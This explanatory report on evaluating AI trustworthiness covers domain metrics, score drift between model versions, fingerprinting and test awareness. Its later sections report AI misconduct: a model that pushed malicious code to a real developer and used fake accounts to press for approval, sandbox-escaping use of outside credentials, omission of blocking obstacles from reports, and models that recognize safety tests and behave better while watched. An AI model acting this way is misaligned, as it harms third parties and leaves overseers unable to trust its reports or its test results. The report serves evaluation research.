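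The team started from the eight dimensions in TrustLLM and looked for problems that could disrupt learning, such as invented facts or a rude tone that discourages a student. This produced five metrics made up of 20 measures. The engineers also wanted to examine individual answers, and a model's average benchmark score doesn't help with that, so the team calculated the measures for each response and designed displays that mark where in the text a problem occurs.

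The engineers then used the metrics to choose between prompt templates, the standing instructions that shape the textbook's answers. They compared answers in pairs and picked the better one in each pair. With the metrics visible, they agreed more often and noticed risks they had overlooked. Coscia and colleagues concluded that the metrics could guide and speed up the work, but that experts still had to decide what to do when two goals conflicted.

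Greater agreement makes the process more repeatable, but it doesn't prove the choices were better. If a display marks the same sentence for everyone, people may agree because of the mark, even when it is wrong. Some of the engineers had also helped design the metrics. A stronger test would give the chosen and rejected answers to students and compare how much they learned. Teachers might have chosen different measures, since they see what students do with an answer after reading it.

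### Scoring air traffic control errors by their consequences

Experts can also decide how serious each error is. Air traffic controllers give pilots short spoken instructions, and a system that records nearly every word correctly can still get the runway wrong. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, developed a way to score such errors by their consequences. According to *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (Voss, 2026), they presented the work on October 24, 2026, at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. An earlier version, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026), was smaller and used a simpler score.

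In the main test, a model reads a written instruction and identifies the actions in it and the details of each action. The test has 500 instructions from American and European air traffic, which five controllers labeled by hand. To set the weights, the team asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. An aircraft's callsign, its altitude and the runway each have a weight of 1, a heading 0.8, a condition such as "after passing RIVER" 0.5, a radio frequency 0.4 and the name of a control unit 0.2.

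The team calculated two scores for each action. Let wᵢ be the weight of detail i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model gets that detail right and 0 if it doesn't. AR-Lin is an ordinary weighted average, while AR-Geo is a geometric one:

AR-Lin = Σwᵢmᵢ / Σwᵢ

AR-Geo = exp(Σwᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σwᵢ)

The constant ε is 0.00001 and prevents the formula from taking the logarithm of zero. An action that the model misses altogether scores 0. Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to line up on runway 20 after another aircraft has landed. The relevant details are the callsign, the runway and the condition, and their weights total 2.5.

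| Mistake | Share of details correct | AR-Lin | AR-Geo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Missing condition | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The simple share treats the two mistakes as equal. AR-Geo gives the wrong runway a score near zero, so the correct callsign and condition can't offset it. But fixed weights have a weakness, because the seriousness of a missing condition depends on the condition. In this example, without the condition, the aircraft could enter the runway while the other one was landing, which may be as dangerous as going to the wrong runway.

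For a single action, AR-Geo is almost exactly ε raised to the power (1 − AR-Lin). The two scores therefore always rank two answers to the same one-action instruction in the same order, but their averages over several instructions can rank models differently. A model that gets only the runway wrong in each of two one-action instructions averages 0.60 on AR-Lin and 0.01 on AR-Geo. A model that gets everything right in the first and nothing right in the second averages 0.50 on both. ε also determines how harsh the penalty is, although Chang and colleagues say that AR-Geo avoids an adjustable severity setting. With an ε of 0.01, the wrong runway would score 0.16 instead of 0.01. The team tried other values of ε and found that the main rankings stayed stable.

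Controllers' judgements support the method. They rated the acceptability of 200 model outputs, and their ratings correlated more strongly with AR-Geo (0.68) and AR-Lin (0.59) than with F1 (0.44), a standard accuracy score that weights all kinds of detail equally. When controllers chose between two outputs, one more accurately worded and the other safer, AR-Geo matched their choice 76% of the time and AR-Lin 64%.

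### What the new score changed

The team tested eight models with only the task's format and definitions in the prompt. These four show the main pattern.

| Model | F1 | AR-Lin | AR-Geo | Instructions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8% |

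Chang and colleagues describe the difference between F1 and AR-Geo as a gap between apparent accuracy and safety. The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because AR-Geo is lower than AR-Lin by design whenever a model gets only some of an action's details right. The last column is clearer evidence, since it shows that even GPT-5.4 missed something in more than half of the instructions.

GPT-5.1 leads DeepSeek-V4-Flash on F1 but trails it on both new scores, AR-Lin and AR-Geo. The reversal comes from the weights and from checking whether the model connected each detail to the right action. It doesn't depend on AR-Geo's severe penalty, since it also appears in AR-Lin.

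Better prompts and training helped considerably. With rules and examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 61% of the instructions fully correct, the best result in the study. Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in two ways. Ordinary training raised its AR-Geo to 0.515, and training that gave more weight to critical details raised it to 0.686. The second method also produced a better F1, so the improvement on critical details did not reduce general accuracy. None of these systems is close to being safe for real air traffic, as the team says.

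Even this score needs a separate count of serious errors, because it is an average over 500 instructions. One wrong runway in an otherwise perfect test would lower it by at most 0.002, much as a rare deletion of records barely affects an agent's safety score.

### Missed danger and false alarms in readbacks

Pilots read instructions back so that controllers can catch misunderstandings. In a second test, models had to label each readback as correct or rate the danger of its error as high, critical or extreme. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 readbacks, 300 correct and 700 with an error. Errors are much rarer in real traffic, so the results don't estimate how a model would perform there.

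Some results look better than they are because 70% of the readbacks in the test contain errors. A model that reported an error every time would score 70%. Without special prompting or training, the three smallest models scored only 71% to 72%.

The team also measured how often a model rated a readback as less dangerous than it was. GPT-4o mini did this on 45.9% of all readbacks, or 66% of the 700 that contained an error, since a model can't underrate a correct readback. Qwen-plus did so on only 4.9% of all readbacks, even though the two models had almost the same AR-Geo on the first test (0.338 and 0.343). A model's accuracy in reading instructions therefore did little to predict whether it would recognize danger.

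A model can also have a low rate of underrating because it raises the alarm too often, just as it can assist with little fraud because it refuses too many requests. Llama 3.1 8B underrated only 3.1% of readbacks but assigned the right level to just 24.4%, fewer than the 30% it would have got right by always answering "high". After training, it assigned the right level to 93.6% but underrated 8.0%. A controller would probably prefer the trained version because constant false alarms make warnings useless, but a buyer looking only at missed danger would choose the untrained one.

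### A common core with local metrics

*Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) argues that how a model is used determines which risks matter and therefore what to measure. Invented statements are a serious fault in a summary of search results but may be harmless when brainstorming a story. On this view, a taxonomy is a set of risks from which each organization chooses those that apply to it.

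The objection is that buyers then can't compare models. An AR-Geo of 0.54 doesn't show how a model would perform in a classroom, and the textbook's five metrics can't rank models for an insurer. Local metrics also take a lot of work. The textbook team worked for a year, and the aviation team needed ratings from 40 controllers. A small company may have to rely on a general index. A supplier that designs its own metrics could also pick the weights after seeing the results, and could make either model A or model B above win.

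One compromise is for evaluators to run a common core of metrics on every model in the same way, and for each organization to add metrics for its own use. The core would suit harms that are unacceptable almost everywhere, such as help with weapons, and would let a buyer rule out weak candidates cheaply. The insurer could then have its claims staff rate how serious each kind of mistake is before they see any results. The staff would probably give a wrong bank account or payment amount a high weight and a misspelt greeting a low one.

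The compromise works only if the core and local results stay separate. Averaging them would bring back the problem of choosing a weight. A core score also can't replace the local test, since even two tests within air traffic control produced such different results for GPT-4o mini and Qwen-plus.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict between comparability and relevance by publishing the component results along with the total. The insurer could then apply its own weights to the refusal and over-refusal rates of every model in an index without running a new test. ImpactBench goes further by letting readers trace a total back to individual metrics and conversations. Reweighting can't make up for missing test items, though, so if an index only tests answers about weapons, the insurer would still need separate evidence of how the models handle insurance claims.

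## Comparing versions: how far a trust score carries over

When the insurer tests a model for its own use, the results apply only to that checkpoint, and developers often replace their models within months. Successive models sold or published under one name, such as Alibaba's Qwen, form a release line. A buyer may assume that a score for one model in the line roughly holds for the next. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Moving Target* by running the same benchmarks on successive models.

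### Twelve checkpoints from four release lines

The team tested three generations each of four open-weight model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every checkpoint received the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social bias, ToxiGen covers toxic statements, and XSTest covers harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The team averaged each checkpoint's results over three wordings of every item.

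The score drift rate is the change from one generation to the next, in percentage points:

score drift rate = 100 × (new model's score − old model's score)

Qwen2 scored 51.3% on TruthfulQA and Qwen2.5 scored 24.7%, so the drift rate is 100 × (0.247 − 0.513), or −26.6 pp. Each line has ten such changes, two for each benchmark, which the table summarizes using the published scores.

| Release line | Average size of change | Declines | Largest change |
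|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 pp | 7 of 10 | −26.6 pp (TruthfulQA) |
| Yi | 8.6 pp | 3 of 10 | +15.5 pp (BBQ) |
| Gemma | 8.3 pp | 5 of 10 | +34.7 pp (BBQ) |
| Mistral | 3.7 pp | 4 of 10 | +6.5 pp (BBQ and ToxiGen) |

The 40 changes averaged 8.00 percentage points, ignoring direction. Nineteen of them (47.5%) were declines, so a buyer who assumed a newer model would score at least as well would have been wrong nearly half the time.

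Sampling error alone would produce some drift. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues pooled each line's results over its three generations and simulated 5,000 sets of scores with no change between generations. The average difference was 2.22 pp. This figure is probably too low, because the simulation treats the three wordings as independent. In the worst case, a model gets exactly the same items right in every wording, so three wordings provide no more information than one. The expected difference would then be 2.22 × √3, or about 3.8 pp, still less than half of the observed drift.

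Rankings didn't carry over reliably either. The highest-scoring line changed in nine of ten comparisons, compared with an average of 7.5 if the four lines were ranked at random. This gives a buyer no reason to rely on an earlier ranking, though four lines are too few to prove that one is useless.

### How much of the drift comes from the test

The scores clearly changed, but it is less clear how much the models' behaviour did. The four largest changes account for a third of the total drift, and the median change was only 5.7 percentage points. Some of the largest changes look suspicious. BBQ questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. The first two Gemma models scored 31.7% and 30.3%, and the third scored 65.0%. Models of this size can usually beat guessing on such questions, so the low scores may come from the prompts or from how a program read the answers.

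The team limited each answer to 64 tokens, roughly 50 words. One of the three wordings included an instruction to reason before answering, and the program took the last option letter as the answer. If the limit cut the reasoning short, that letter might belong to an option the model would have rejected in a longer answer. The program found a letter in 98.6% of answers on average, but that figure doesn't measure how often the letter was the model's actual answer.

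The limit on the reasoning wording probably can't explain all of Qwen's fall on TruthfulQA. If Qwen2 scored 51.3% on every wording and Qwen2.5 scored zero on that one, the average would fall by about 17 percentage points, not 26.6. But a model that explains its answer before giving it could also lose marks on the other wordings, where the program took the first option letter it found. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for each test, so nobody can check the individual answers.

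TruthfulQA scores fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points per generation, but without the single change from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, they rose by 0.3 points. The study is therefore poor evidence that newer models are less truthful.

The team also changed four of the five benchmarks. For XSTest, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about refusing and based the correct answer on the type of request, instead of observing whether the model refused. They turned CrowS-Pairs into a forced choice between two options, where guessing would give 50%, and no checkpoint scored above 58.3%. Changes in scores this close to chance may have little to do with bias.

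All 12 models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the team ran them in compressed form. One of the supposed generations is only a larger model, since Yi released its 6-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter version 1.5 models at the same time. Model size doesn't explain the overall result, though, because drift still averaged 7.68 percentage points across the steps that kept size constant.

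Fan and colleagues don't extend their findings to larger models, commercial services or the standard forms of the benchmarks. Their study is good evidence against reusing an old score without a new test, whether the model or the procedure caused the drift, but much weaker evidence of how far the models' trustworthiness changed.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Anyone can check which open-weight checkpoint they are running. The insurer can't do this with a commercial service, because a provider can change the weights, their precision or the software that runs them without changing the model's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which Fan and colleagues cite, found large shifts between closely spaced versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

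An outside auditor can look for such changes by comparing new answers with old ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues developed two tests for this in their work on item response theory, which estimates a model's ability from its answers to items of known difficulty. One, the ability-shift test, requires an earlier estimate of the model's ability on a benchmark. The auditor runs 40 items, estimates the ability again and checks whether the difference is large enough for a 40-item test to detect.

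The team tried to tell apart all 8,911 pairs of 134 models. For 99.5% of the pairs, a 40-item test on at least one of eight benchmarks was enough. However, most of those pairs were different products, which are easier to tell apart than two versions of one product. Of the 41 pairs the test couldn't separate, 24 were snapshots or size variants from the same company. The test is therefore weakest at comparing versions of one product, the case that worries the insurer most. An auditor who uses all eight benchmarks needs 320 items, 40 for each.

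The team's check for improbable answer patterns missed most models instructed to be cautious throughout an evaluation, but the ability-shift test flagged 84% of those runs.

The response-fingerprint test compares models' individual answers instead of their overall ability. Two models can have the same ability but pass and fail different items. The 41 pairs that the ability test couldn't separate still differed on a median of 1,052 items, and no pair of models differed on fewer than 284. To test the method, the team queried 16 services again on 500 selected items and matched each service to the saved answers it most resembled. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two of the catalogue entries appeared to run the same weights, and the method correctly did not separate them.

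A fingerprint is useful only if the auditor knows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. On Do-Not-Answer, repeated runs of the same service differed on a median of 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, the median was 25%, because a small change in wording can move an answer across the scorer's threshold.

One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with 2.0% expected from resampling. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that its behaviour had changed. That conclusion depends on the low baseline, because a 33.6% difference would be much weaker evidence of change for a service with the median variation of 25%.

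The insurer could save its chatbot's answers to a few hundred prompts on the day it approves the model, repeat the prompts that week to measure ordinary variation, and run them again every month. A difference larger than this ordinary variation would show that the behaviour had changed, but not why or whether it had become worse, so the insurer would then have to rerun its full tests.

### A compressed copy is another version

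Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and they may keep the original name. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) examines compression by low-rank factorization, which replaces a large table of weights with two smaller ones whose product is close to the original. A table with n rows and m columns holds nm numbers, while the two smaller tables together hold r(n + m), where the developer chooses r. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and an r of 1,024, this reduces the count from about 16.8 million numbers to 8.4 million.

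The team compressed Llama 2 13B to half its size with three versions of this method. The effects differed by property.

| Property | What the team tested | Effect of compression |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy of training data | Completing addresses from the Enron emails | Less leakage with all three methods |
| Privacy in conversation | Repeating personal details given earlier | More leakage, except when the prompt included examples of disclosure |
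| Robustness | Accuracy lost when an attacker alters the text | Usually a smaller loss |
| Ethics | Judging whether an action is wrong | Worse, by up to 40% when the prompt gave no examples |
| Fairness | Predicting incomes without differences by sex, race or age | Almost unchanged with one method, worse with the others |

A buyer who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss these changes. The compressed models leaked less private information from their training data but usually leaked more of what a user had told them. The second result matters more for a chatbot that reads customers' files.

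Some of the gains may be side effects of lost ability. For example, a model that has lost detail from its weights has fewer email addresses to reveal. Asante and colleagues define robustness as the fall in accuracy under attack. Like MLCommons' resilience gap, this measure favours a model that scored worse to begin with. The team also compressed a base model, which had not been trained as a chatbot, so the effects on a finished chatbot could differ.

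Further training creates a new version too. Asante and colleagues trained the smaller Llama 2 7B on mathematics and then used jailbreaks to make it approve of immoral actions. The share of immoral actions it labelled as not wrong rose from 10.2% before the training to 91.8% afterwards. Nothing in the training concerned ethics, so an insurer that trains a model on past claims shouldn't assume that the original's safety results still apply.

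### What system cards compare

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, reporting the model's abilities, risks and test results, often alongside those of earlier models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means "it scored better on a set of evals someone built" (evals are evaluations, or tests). The claim therefore depends on which tests the developer ran and which earlier model it chose for comparison.

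The choice of predecessor greatly affects how much Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, appears to have improved. In one test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, and checked whether the model used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

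That is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but it may not be an improvement over Opus 5.5, since detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points would take about 60,000 independent scenarios per model. Someone already using Opus 5.5 would have little reason to expect better behaviour on this test.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra was more mixed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports similar scores on most alignment tests and fewer improper actions by the newer model in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the newer model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This decline would matter more than the improvement elsewhere if the insurer's agent couldn't open a customer's receipt and decided the claim without saying so. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially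 reduced the omissions. A company that uses the model without those instructions can't assume the same benefit.

Developers also change their tests between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes new and harder tests of safeguards. Harder tests are useful when the old ones are saturated, but a score on them can't be compared with an older model's score on the easier version.

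Published scores can also change after release. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved check found 11 cases in which the model reached an answer in an unintended way. When the company blocked those routes and reran the questions, the model still got eight right. The correction is tiny, but a buyer who copied the original figure would need its date to know which version of the score it was.

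*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations with laboratory experiments. A drug that slows the growth of two lines of cancer cells might not work on a third, or in a patient. Similarly, a model that finds errors planted in a published laboratory procedure may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. A better score supports a claim about the conditions tested, and broader claims need further evidence.

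### When a model recognizes the test

Two models' results on identical scenarios may not be comparable if only one of the models recognizes the scenarios as tests. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

Anthropic measures this awareness with tools that examine a model's internal activity. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with these tools reviews each conversation from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

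*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a much higher figure from the institute's own test. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two results are compatible, because the scenarios were different and a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Neither figure shows how often the model would have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real. cheema likewise criticizes the system card for giving little indication of the direction or size of the effect.

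OpenAI faces a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did.

Awareness could create an apparent improvement with no change in conduct. Let w be the share of test scenarios that a model recognizes, s its rate of misconduct when it recognizes a test, and r its rate when it doesn't. Then

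measured misconduct = w × s + (1 − w) × r

Suppose two models both misbehave in 10% of situations they take to be real and never in ones they recognize as tests. If the older model recognizes half of the test scenarios and the newer one recognizes 90%, their measured rates are 5% and 1%. The newer model looks five times safer, although both would behave the same in real use.

The same uncertainty arose after a security incident in July 2026. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of models that had internet access and some safeguards switched off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real developer unconnected to the test, then used fake accounts to press for its approval, which the developer never gave. Mythos 5 went outside its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. In later experiments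 by Anthropic and UK AISI, newer models showed far less of this behaviour. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but UK AISI could not rule out that the models were being careful because they recognized that they were being tested.

Awareness can also make measured conduct worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for UK AISI. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. This reasoning does not justify dismissing the attacks as harmless, because the model had made the same mistake about a real person in July, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of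 misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. Developers can make good results more informative by making tests harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, which provides evidence beyond a fixed set of tests. None of this guarantees that a developer has found every case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

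### Keeping scores comparable

The first practical rule is to record the exact checkpoint and test date with every score. Fan and colleagues recommend retesting after any change to the model's weights, size, training recipe, chat template or tokenizer. They don't recommend a fixed schedule, because they can't tell from their data how many months a score remains valid. The insurer should also retest after changing its filter or instructions, or switching to a compressed copy of the model. If a provider doesn't reveal the checkpoint, the insurer can save the model's answers as a fingerprint.

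When evaluators update a test, they should also keep some items fixed and run the new items on the older model. Suppose the insurer's older chatbot declined 160 of 200 fraudulent requests, or 80%. Claims staff then replace half of the requests with harder ones, and the newer model declines 156 of the revised 200, or 78%. The lower percentage suggests that the newer model is slightly worse, but running the revised test on both models could show that it is better.

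| Requests | Older model declines | Newer model declines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kept from the first test | 82 | 90 |
| 100 new and harder | 54 | 66 |
| Revised test, total of 200 | 136 (68%) | 156 (78%) |

On the same 200 requests, the newer model does 10 percentage points better. If it had improved only on the old requests, the insurer might suspect that those requests had entered its training data. Improvement on both the old and the new half makes that less likely, though the model could still have recognized both as tests.

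New items also help when a developer may have trained against the old ones. mkatavic, a commenter on LessWrong, points out that a lower misalignment score could mean either better alignment or better concealment. The commenter would find improvement more convincing if developers introduced new tests with each generation of models, not directly linked to the old tests, and ran them on older models too. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* partly follows this approach. It expands a set of tests the institute first used in 2025 and runs it on both new and older models. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't rule out concealment if the newer models are also better at recognizing the new tests.

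If the insurer saves every answer and later changes only its model judge, it can rescore the old answers without running the old model again. If it changes the requests, it needs new answers from the old model, so it should collect them before the provider withdraws that model.
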